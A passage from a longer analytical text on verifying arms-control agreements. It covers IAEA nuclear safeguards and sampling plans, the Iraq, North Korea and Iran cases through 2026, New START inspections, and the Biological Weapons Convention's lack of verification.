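Recounting all the nuclear material at each visit would be slow and expensive, so inspectors install cameras and put seals on stores to show whether anyone has opened them. If the seals are intact and the cameras have recorded nobody touching the material, the last count still holds. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Nuclear Engineering International describes seals and cameras as a complement to accountancy, since they can only preserve a count that inspectors have already made.

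At the end of each period the inspectors work out the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For fuel rods, which inspectors can count, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero. For powders and liquids it almost never is, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. If a very large reprocessing plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors could not rule out a theft there by checking the accounts alone, so the IAEA has to rely more on cameras, automatic instruments and inspectors on site.

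Small differences between declared and measured values are normal, so the inspectors need a rule for which ones to pursue. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains that they compare the two values for each item they check, and a difference above a set threshold raises an alarm. They then ask the government for an explanation, repeat the measurement or have the operator stop a process line for a recount. If that doesn't resolve the difference, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection beyond the usual areas. Its 35-nation Board of Governors can report a country to the UN Security Council.

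The IAEA can report a country if it cannot verify that the country's nuclear material is still in peaceful use, even without proof that the country is building a bomb. Baker sums up the principle as "guilty until verified innocent", but adds that in practice the IAEA seems to save its reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations.

Even a false declaration can help, because a government that has to give details may contradict itself. In 2007, Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged to be very likely a secret reactor. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, and said it was for hospital treatment rooms. The shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the building was destroyed.

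### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of that amount, with shorter times for material that needs less work before it can go into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time goal |
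|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 12 months |

For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity. It puts numbers on what is militarily significant and what counts as detection in time, both of which Paul Nitze's standard for the INF Treaty left open.

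### How many containers to check

The detection goal determines how many items inspectors have to examine. Suppose a store has 200 containers, each holding 0.5 kg of plutonium. To collect 8 kg, a government would have to empty 16 of them and hide the theft, perhaps by refilling them with something else. To detect it, inspectors need to find only one of the 16.

Let N be the number of containers, n the number that inspectors check at random, d the number of tampered containers, and b the accepted chance that inspectors will miss every tampered one.

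1. Any one container escapes checking with probability 1 − n/N.
2. All d tampered containers escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d.
3. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives n = N(1 − b^(1/d)).

For a 90% chance of detection, b is 0.1. The sixteenth root of 0.1 is about 0.866, so n = 200 × 0.134 = 26.8, and inspectors need to open 27 containers, fewer than one in seven. They have to choose the containers at random, because a government that knew which 27 they would open could empty any of the others without being caught.

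Raising the chance of detection to 95% takes 35 checks, and raising it to 99% takes about 50. To be certain, the inspectors would have to check 185 containers, because they might check all 184 untouched ones first.

A government could also take a little from many containers. If it removed a tenth of the plutonium from each, it would have to take from 160 of the 200, and by the formula inspectors would need to check just three. But a quick radiation reading may not show that a container is 10% short. Inspectors therefore measure many containers roughly to find any that are missing a lot of plutonium, and a few precisely to find smaller shortfalls.

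Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, treat the IAEA formula as an approximation. The error is small here, as an exact calculation gives 26 checks instead of 27. A more important simplification, described in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, is that the plans treat every item in a group as holding the same mass, while a thief would empty as few items as possible. If ten of the containers held 0.8 kg each, emptying those ten would yield the whole 8 kg, and 27 checks would detect the theft only about 77% of the time.

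### Are the goals too lax?

Critics have long argued that the significant quantities are too high. Baker reports their view that a bomb could need two to eight times less material than the IAEA assumes. The sampling formula shows how much this would matter in the store of 200 containers:

| Plutonium needed for a bomb | Containers to empty | Checks for a 90% chance | Chance of detection with 27 checks |
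|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 16 | 27 | 90% |
| 4 kg | 8 | about 50 | 69% |
| 1 kg | 2 | 137 | 25% |

The IAEA replies that a significant quantity is an approximate figure that allows for what a country would lose while processing the material and shaping the parts, not the least material an expert designer could use. It is also a planning target, and inspectors may pursue smaller discrepancies. The plutonium figure seems reasonable for a first, simple bomb, since the one dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg. The reply is weaker for a country that has a more advanced design or takes 4 kg from each of two plants. The IAEA has partly dealt with the second problem by planning inspections for a country as a whole rather than for each facility separately.

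The time goals are more outdated. Critics say they date from when enrichment was much slower. In November 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a week or less. A government that started just after a monthly visit could finish before the next one. Random visits averaging one a month would help only somewhat, because the chance of a visit in any given week would be about 20%.

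The IAEA has responded with unannounced inspections at enrichment plants, and it can visit more often or use cameras where the risk is high. These measures answer much of the criticism as long as the government cooperates. But the Institute warned that if Iran delayed inspectors' access, the IAEA might not promptly detect a rapid attempt to produce weapons-grade uranium. Scheduling more frequent visits would not solve that problem.

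### Iraq's programme outside the accounts

Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site and at secret plants elsewhere. The IAEA learned the extent of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access.

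The main problem in Iraq was that inspectors were checking whether material had gone missing from declared sites, while the secret programme had its own sites and largely its own material. More seals or larger samples at Tuwaitha would have made no difference. The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements with NPT members covered all the nuclear material in a country, but in practice inspectors verified only what the government had declared.

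Iraq also planned to exploit the gaps between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection and make one bomb before anyone could stop it, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

### How North Korea's figures gave it away

The next case went better for the inspectors. In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing building at Yongbyon and sent the samples to laboratories.

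Inspectors can tell when plutonium was last separated by measuring how much americium it contains. One plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, slowly decays into the element americium, and reprocessing removes whatever has built up. The particles from Yongbyon indicated several reprocessing operations over several years, but North Korea had declared only one. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel.

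The inspectors could tell the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. It might have been a few grams or enough for a bomb or two. American satellite photographs showed two sites near Yongbyon that looked like hidden waste stores, and samples from them might have shown the amount. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April.

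A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's declared plutonium programme for eight years but did not resolve the discrepancy. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and carried out its first nuclear test in 2006. Inspectors had found evidence of cheating fourteen years before that test, which gave governments plenty of time to act, but none found a lasting response.

### The Additional Protocol

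After Iraq, governments wanted the IAEA to look for undeclared sites as well. In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the purpose of this reform was to verify that a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. Some of the changes needed new legal powers, which the IAEA set out in a 1997 model agreement called the Additional Protocol.

A country that accepts the protocol must declare not only its nuclear material but also its mines, its closed facilities, every building on a nuclear site, nuclear research that uses no uranium or plutonium, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to declare the other buildings at Tuwaitha. A country with a secret programme then has to hide its suppliers and workshops as well as its uranium, or give a false account of them that inspectors can test.

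Inspectors can also visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, and to look around and use radiation detectors if the samples do not resolve their doubts. There is a loophole, since a government may say it cannot provide access to such a location. It must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, such as access to somewhere nearby.

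The protocol is voluntary. Baker reports that over half of the countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty have adopted it, including most of those with a lot of nuclear material. The IAEA does not rule out undeclared facilities in countries without the protocol. If a country has adopted it, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999. This conclusion is not proof, because it rests on finding no sign of diversion or undeclared activity after a wide search.

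### Why the IAEA needs tips

Inspectors' right to visit any location is of little use unless they know where to go. The IAEA studies satellite images, public information and its own records, but Baker finds that it has no method for detecting secret sites that is as systematic as its checks at declared ones. It depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, and Baker considers these irreplaceable because the agencies have spies, better satellites and records of who is buying specialised parts.

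Intelligence agencies also need the inspectors, because other countries have good reason to distrust an accusation based on a rival's secret evidence. An environmental sample that the IAEA has collected and analysed is more credible. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents the United States had passed on, supposedly showing an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger, were not authentic.

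Together, the two kinds of monitor have done well as far as anyone knows. Baker finds no known major failure of inspections in countries with the Additional Protocol. But as with the test-ban network, that record leaves out any undetected violations, and the countries that agree to the protocol may be the ones with the least to hide. Also, no treaty requires intelligence agencies to share tips, and they are likely to look hardest at their governments' opponents.

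### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran has at different times had the strictest IAEA inspections and some of the weakest. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 until February 2006, when the IAEA's Board of Governors reported it to the UN Security Council.

In 2015 Iran and six powers, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. For fifteen years, Iran would keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and enrich to no more than 3.67% uranium-235. In return, the other parties would lift sanctions. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. The Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor the deal (IAEA, 2025).

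The monitoring went well beyond normal safeguards. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily and tracked both the supply of uranium ore and the production of centrifuge parts. Iran would have needed secret sources of both to run a secret enrichment plant, so inspectors had several separate chances to detect one. An IAEA report put the cost of this monitoring, including the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million a year.

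The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops. Two months later it started enriching uranium to 60%, a level from which it takes little further work to reach weapons grade.

Iran did most of this enrichment at declared plants where inspectors were still measuring the product. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that. At 60%, the whole stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's accounts were accurate until shortly before the bombing, but they did not stop Iran from building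 up the material.

Since 2021 the IAEA had been unable to count Iran's centrifuges, so it could not tell whether Iran had made enough for another plant. Without the Additional Protocol, it also could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear activities.

### After the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

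In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed procedures for new inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that month. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution, but it still let inspectors into undamaged sites, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify*. It never let them into the bombed sites. Inspections stopped when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is far less of a concern than the missing stock.

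The IAEA should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, but it has gone well over a year without seeing Iran's. In June 2026 it reported that it could not give the amount, composition or location of any of Iran's enriched uranium. Satellite photographs had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched material, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

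Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission, in its latest quarterly report of 13 November, that it does not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant or whether the plant contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is somewhere in the tunnels. Iran has therefore declared a plant without giving inspectors anything to check.

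Iran blames the attacks for the halt in inspections. It told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the United States was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran argued that the United States, as a Board member, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets.

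The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling, and say that Grossi has found no technical obstacle to inspections. The IAEA says Iran cannot suspend its legal obligations under any circumstances. Iran's fear is plausible, since one of the governments that would receive the findings has already bombed the sites. But the attacks do not explain why Iran ended much of the monitoring in 2021, or why it had left questions about undeclared sites unanswered since 2019.

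The Board was slow to act on its own finding. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four Western powers, lists the meetings at which the Board gave Iran more time instead of reporting it to the Security Council. Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters that the Board finally did so on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia and China against. Both can veto action in the Security Council, so The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considered new penalties unlikely.

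Even if Iran lets the inspectors back in, they will have to find and measure the uranium again rather than continue from their earlier accounts. Some of it may be under rubble. The IAEA and Western powers believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60% survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. If the inspectors find less than 440.9 kg of it, they will have to work out whether the bombs destroyed the rest or someone removed it, without seals or camera recordings from the months in between.

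## New START inspections

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied on missiles being much easier to count than uranium. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010. It took effect on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. For its first nine years in force, each country's inspectors visited the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases to check its declarations.

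### From counting launchers to counting warheads

The first American-Soviet agreements on long-range missiles, SALT I, had no inspections. Baker reports that the Soviet Union rejected them for fear of spying, so each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes. These are large and slow to build, so satellites could count them. But a satellite can't see how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew despite the freeze.

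SALT I is an arms control version of the proportional rule, since it limited only what the two sides could monitor. That made it easy to verify, but it left out much of what mattered.

The START I treaty of 1991 counted warheads indirectly. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of launcher, so counting the launchers gave an upper limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. That limit could be far too high. In July 2009, this method gave the United States more than 5,900 deployed warheads, when the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019).

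New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. It set three limits for each country:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not

A missile counted as deployed when it was in its launcher. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry several, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a guide the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that the third limit was meant to stop either side from building up spare launchers it could quickly fill.

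There were few of these weapons to count. In March 2022, Russia declared 526 deployed missiles and bombers, 761 launchers and bombers in total, and 1,474 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Long-range missiles are also hard to hide for years, for the reasons Nitze gave in defending the INF Treaty. New START allowed each country to station its land-based missiles and bombers only at declared bases. Truck-mounted missiles could leave their base, but they depended on it for maintenance.

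### What the two sides told each other

Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types and locations, and updated it twice a year. Every missile and bomber had a unique serial number that inspectors could read on site. If they found a missile whose number was not listed for that base, they knew the list was wrong.

The two sides also sent notifications between updates, of which the U.S. State Department counted 43 types. A government had five days to report that it had taken a missile out of its launcher. It had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, which helped the other side follow the missile by satellite. The department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reported over 2,300 notifications in little more than a year.

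New START barred each country from blinding, jamming or destroying the other's satellites, or hiding weapons from them. It still allowed shelters for weapons, as well as normal cover at missile bases. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so each country relied on its own intelligence, including satellites, to find secret ones.

The treaty also provided for sharing flight-test data from up to five launches a year. The data may have added little. Baker reports that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, suggested that the treaty included this provision because senators mistakenly thought the data useful for verification.

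### One visit to a missile base

Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight were Type Two inspections, mostly at storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. START I had allowed 28, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that those covered 70 sites in four countries, while New START's 18 covered 35 sites in Russia. A Type One inspection also covered what had taken two inspections under START I.

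An American inspection of a Russian silo base went as follows:

1. The United States gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten inspectors would land in Russia. It did not say which base they would visit.
2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base. The Russians had one hour to freeze it. After that, nobody could take missiles away, open silos, or start adding or removing warheads.
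3. The Russians had 24 hours to get the team there. On arrival, they handed over a written statement of how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
4. The team then chose one missile. It used satellite navigation to confirm that it was at the right silo, and watched from nearby as the crew opened it.
5. The crew could take the missile's front section to another building and prepare it out of sight. Inspectors first checked that no other warheads were inside, and they could watch or seal the exits. The crew could put a cover over each warhead to hide its design, but the inspectors had the right to see the covers beforehand.
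6. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count the covered objects from no more than five metres away. If the Russians said that one of them was not nuclear, they had to prove it, and could use a neutron detector to do so.
7. The team compared its count with the written statement and recorded the result.

The inspectors could also look inside one silo that the Russians had declared empty, and read the serial numbers of spare missiles in the maintenance area.

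The Russians handed over their figures before the team chose a missile, so, as with the IAEA's random checks, no false figure was safe.

Even so, ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose a country with 500 missiles secretly put one extra warhead on 50 of them. Ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only five missiles had an extra warhead, the chance would be about 10%. The choice was also not fully random, because inspectors could not reach missiles on a submarine at sea until it came back.

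Both countries used the inspections heavily at first. Each carried out all 18 in 2011, and by October of the second treaty year the United States had done 14 and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Baker finds that Washington mostly confirmed Russian compliance and that Russia's complaints were fairly minor or tenuous. Neither country is widely believed to have kept far more weapons than New START allowed. The inspections may have deterred cheating, but this also means they never had to catch a large violation.

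### The warheads outside the treaty

Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) explains that the limits left out two large groups of weapons, warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons. A country could meet the 1,550 limit by taking warheads off its missiles and storing them, where no inspector would count them. It could later put them back on any missile with room for them.

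Russia has many short-range weapons. Analysts quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* wrote that the United States would have more warheads it could put on long-range missiles and bombers, but that Russia would have the larger arsenal overall. The American government had wanted a later treaty to cover stored and short-range weapons, but the two countries never negotiated one.

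The treaty's limits also did not automatically apply to new long-range weapons that did not fit its definitions. If one side developed such a weapon, the other could raise the issue in the treaty's joint commission.

### How the inspections ended

The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in November it postponed a meeting of the joint commission. It kept sending data and notifications until February 2023, when President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits.

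Washington called the suspension legally invalid. It stopped giving Russia its own data updates in March 2023 and its notifications in June.

The State Department's annual reports to Congress show that the loss of inspections reduced American confidence in Russia's compliance. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. That was 75 more than six months earlier, so ordinary changes in its forces could take it over the limit.

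- **2022:** The United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year, the Arms Control Association reported, but thought it probably had by the end. If Russia had exceeded the limit earlier, the excess was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.
- **2023:** As of July, the State Department saw no significant activity above the limits. Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* quotes its warning that confidence would "diminish over time".
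- **2024:** U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale breach. But it said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number.
- **The last report:** In February 2026 CBS News cited a State Department report from the month before, which estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits.

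The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that both sides could probably still count missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well by satellite. The doubts were about warheads, because the United States no longer received Russia's declared totals, the number on each missile, or notices that a missile had left its launcher. The State Department acknowledged that even full inspections and data would have left some uncertainty about the exact number of warheads.

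American monitoring was therefore roughly back to its SALT I level, good for launchers and poor for warheads, but the warhead limit stayed the same. The proportional rule for AI access would face the same problem if a developer's monitoring got worse after it had widened access. The developer would have to be willing to narrow access again.

### After the treaty

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Trump first said it sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." He promised a better agreement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

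The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no gentlemen's agreement to keep the limits, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow would stay within the limits as long as Washington did. Neither side now has inspections or declarations to check whether the other is doing so.

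Talks on a replacement have made little progress. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman made that remark in late September. Trump wants a three-way treaty with Russia and China. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) describes China as reluctant, partly because its arsenal is much smaller. According to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the three presidents agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks.

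Congress has also lost a source of information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that while New START was in force, the US government had to certify every year that its satellites and other intelligence were good enough to monitor Russia. That duty ended with the treaty.

### Was the monitoring good enough?

New START met Nitze's standard for verification, at least while the inspections lasted. Launchers are visible from space, and inspectors could count the warheads on a missile once its owner opened it up. A few extra warheads could escape notice, but they would matter little next to the 1,550 deployed warheads the treaty allowed. The State Department applied the same reasoning after inspections stopped, and concluded in January 2025 that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security.

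New START inspections covered deployed weapons well but did not cover the rest. The chance of discovering a violation in time depended on its type, because new silos and submarines take years to build, while a country can add stored warheads to existing missiles much faster. Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Gottemoeller warned a Senate committee in February 2026 that Russia could quickly pull ahead in adding warheads if the United States ignored Putin's offer. The end of inspections made this kind of violation harder to detect while it was still small.

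The American response to Russia's refusal did not bring the inspectors back. The United States withheld data, which deprived Russia of some information, but Putin had tied the treaty to the war in Ukraine, which mattered more to him. The United States could also have answered a large violation by loading its own stored warheads onto its missiles. The treaty did not count stored warheads, which made it easier for one side to break the limit quickly but also gave the other side a way to catch up.

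## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without verification

In 1972 governments agreed to ban a whole class of weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins for hostile purposes. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of such weapons (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991, *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*). The BWC had no inspectors, and none of the governments knew how to check that the others were complying. By contrast, SALT I, the missile agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the same year, limited only what satellites could count.

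James Leonard, an American diplomat who worked on the convention, told a congressional hearing in July 2001 that he and his colleagues had thought verification was impossible (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002).

### Why governments signed anyway

In 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention* recounts that the Soviet Union objected at first and opinion shifted after President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969. Many countries kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them, and wanted reliable assurance before giving them up. The United States had already decided to destroy its biological weapons whatever other countries did, so it gave up little by signing.

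The convention defines what it bans by purpose, so a country may hold any organism or equipment for peaceful use if the types and amounts fit that use. A government that suspects a violation can consult the suspected country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Why germs are harder to track than uranium

Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, explained at the 2001 hearing why compliance is hard to verify. A production line for biological agents fits in a small space inside a building with no distinguishing features. Lacey's examples of places that could make biological weapons include breweries, yogurt makers and university laboratories. A government can also hide a uranium centrifuge plant, but few civilian businesses have any use for one.

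Medicine and biological weapons use the same organisms and equipment. A laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines has to grow anthrax bacteria, and so does one that makes anthrax weapons. Uranium also has both peaceful and military uses, but inspectors can learn something about its intended use by measuring how enriched it is.

The third difficulty is that a biological weapon needs very little material. Lacey said that a militarily significant chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, and a comparable biological one only pounds. A nuclear bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, but plutonium does not multiply, so the IAEA can keep accounts of it. Such accounts would be useless for bacteria, because one gram of culture becomes a kilogram after ten doublings, and a laboratory can destroy its stock before an inspection and grow more afterwards.

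Lacey also blamed the convention's wording, which makes the legality of an activity depend on its intent. Leonard disagreed, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1993 ban on chemical weapons also depend on intent and are both reasonably well verified.

Leonard seems right about this, and the ban on chemical weapons is easier to verify. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley, the chief American negotiator, explains that the direct ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of recognisable plants make them. Inspectors can visit every declared plant, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. By contrast, Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of facilities relevant to the BWC.

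### Sverdlovsk and the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union broke the convention from the start. It kept its weapons programme, which dated from the 1920s, and expanded it after signing. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed civilian drugs and vaccines.

Starting in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

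Evidence of where the victims had been could have settled this quickly, because contaminated meat would cause illness wherever people had bought it, while escaped spores would mainly affect people downwind of the laboratory. But the convention gave nobody the right to go and look, and the cause stayed in dispute for thirteen years. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible.

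Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed inside account of the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak, and Russia admitted that the weapons programme had continued after the Soviet Union joined the convention.

Meselson then led a team to the city to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, and farm animals had died of anthrax further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Scientists could still find this evidence more than a decade after the accident.

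After the admission, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain in 1992 to allow visits, but it never opened its military biological laboratories to them.

### The search for verification measures

In September 1991 the convention's members set up the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, to look for ways to verify compliance. Its *Report* (1993) assesses 21 measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite surveillance and monitoring of scientific publications, work from a distance. Others, such as interviews, sampling, audits and medical examinations, require a visit.

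The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden from permitted work. They also examined five combinations, such as declarations with satellite surveillance and visual inspection, and found that some could work better than the same measures used separately. An inspector who has a declaration, for example, has something specific to check. But the experts warned that combining measures could also add to their limitations. Several measures can also fail together, since an undeclared laboratory escapes routine visits, audits and sampling.

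Two trial inspections gave some idea of how inspections would affect industry. The Netherlands and Canada jointly held one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because two cooperative trials cannot show what inspectors from a hostile government might learn.

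### The draft protocol

In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention. By 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of 218 pages with three main parts:

- **Declarations:** each country would report every year on its defences against biological weapons, its high-security laboratories, its work with listed germs and toxins, and certain production plants.
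- **Visits:** inspectors would visit some of the declared sites, chosen at random. The site would decide what they could see.
- **Investigations:** a country could ask for an investigation of a suspicious facility, or of a suspicious outbreak of disease.

On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the other delegations that the United States would not support the text, even with changes. He argued mainly that it would do little to catch or deter cheating. Inspectors would visit a random sample of sites from a list that was itself almost random, and most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons. The United States had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield accurate or complete information.

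A government could therefore declare only its legitimate laboratories, pass every visit and make weapons elsewhere. Its clean record would give other countries false confidence.

Mahley's other main argument was that the protocol would put secrets at risk. The United States had the largest declared biological defence programme of any country in the talks, and feared exposing sensitive parts of it. Companies feared for their trade secrets, because a plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market and its equipment layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. They could restrict what inspectors saw, but Mahley thought this might invite unfounded accusations.

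### What the protocol's supporters answered

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, argued that the United States should have compared the protocol with the convention alone, which had no compulsory declarations, visits or investigations of suspicious facilities. They also noted that the protocol protected business secrets better than the chemical weapons treaty, which already exposed some of the same companies to inspection. Declarations would not have to include trade secrets, and American sites would receive at most seven random visits a year.

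Leonard argued at the hearing that the protocol could deter secret programmes, though he conceded that it could not detect them with high confidence. He reasoned that a government planning one could not be sure that inspectors would find nothing or that no defector would come forward with samples, and that it might overestimate what American intelligence knew.

The supporters had the better argument on commercial secrets but no good answer on coverage. In a country with 50 declared sites, seven random visits a year would give each site a 14% chance of a visit, but an undeclared laboratory would have no chance of one. Pearson and colleagues made the fair reply that the negotiators' mandate did not mention uncovering illicit activity, but in doing so they conceded much of Mahley's case.

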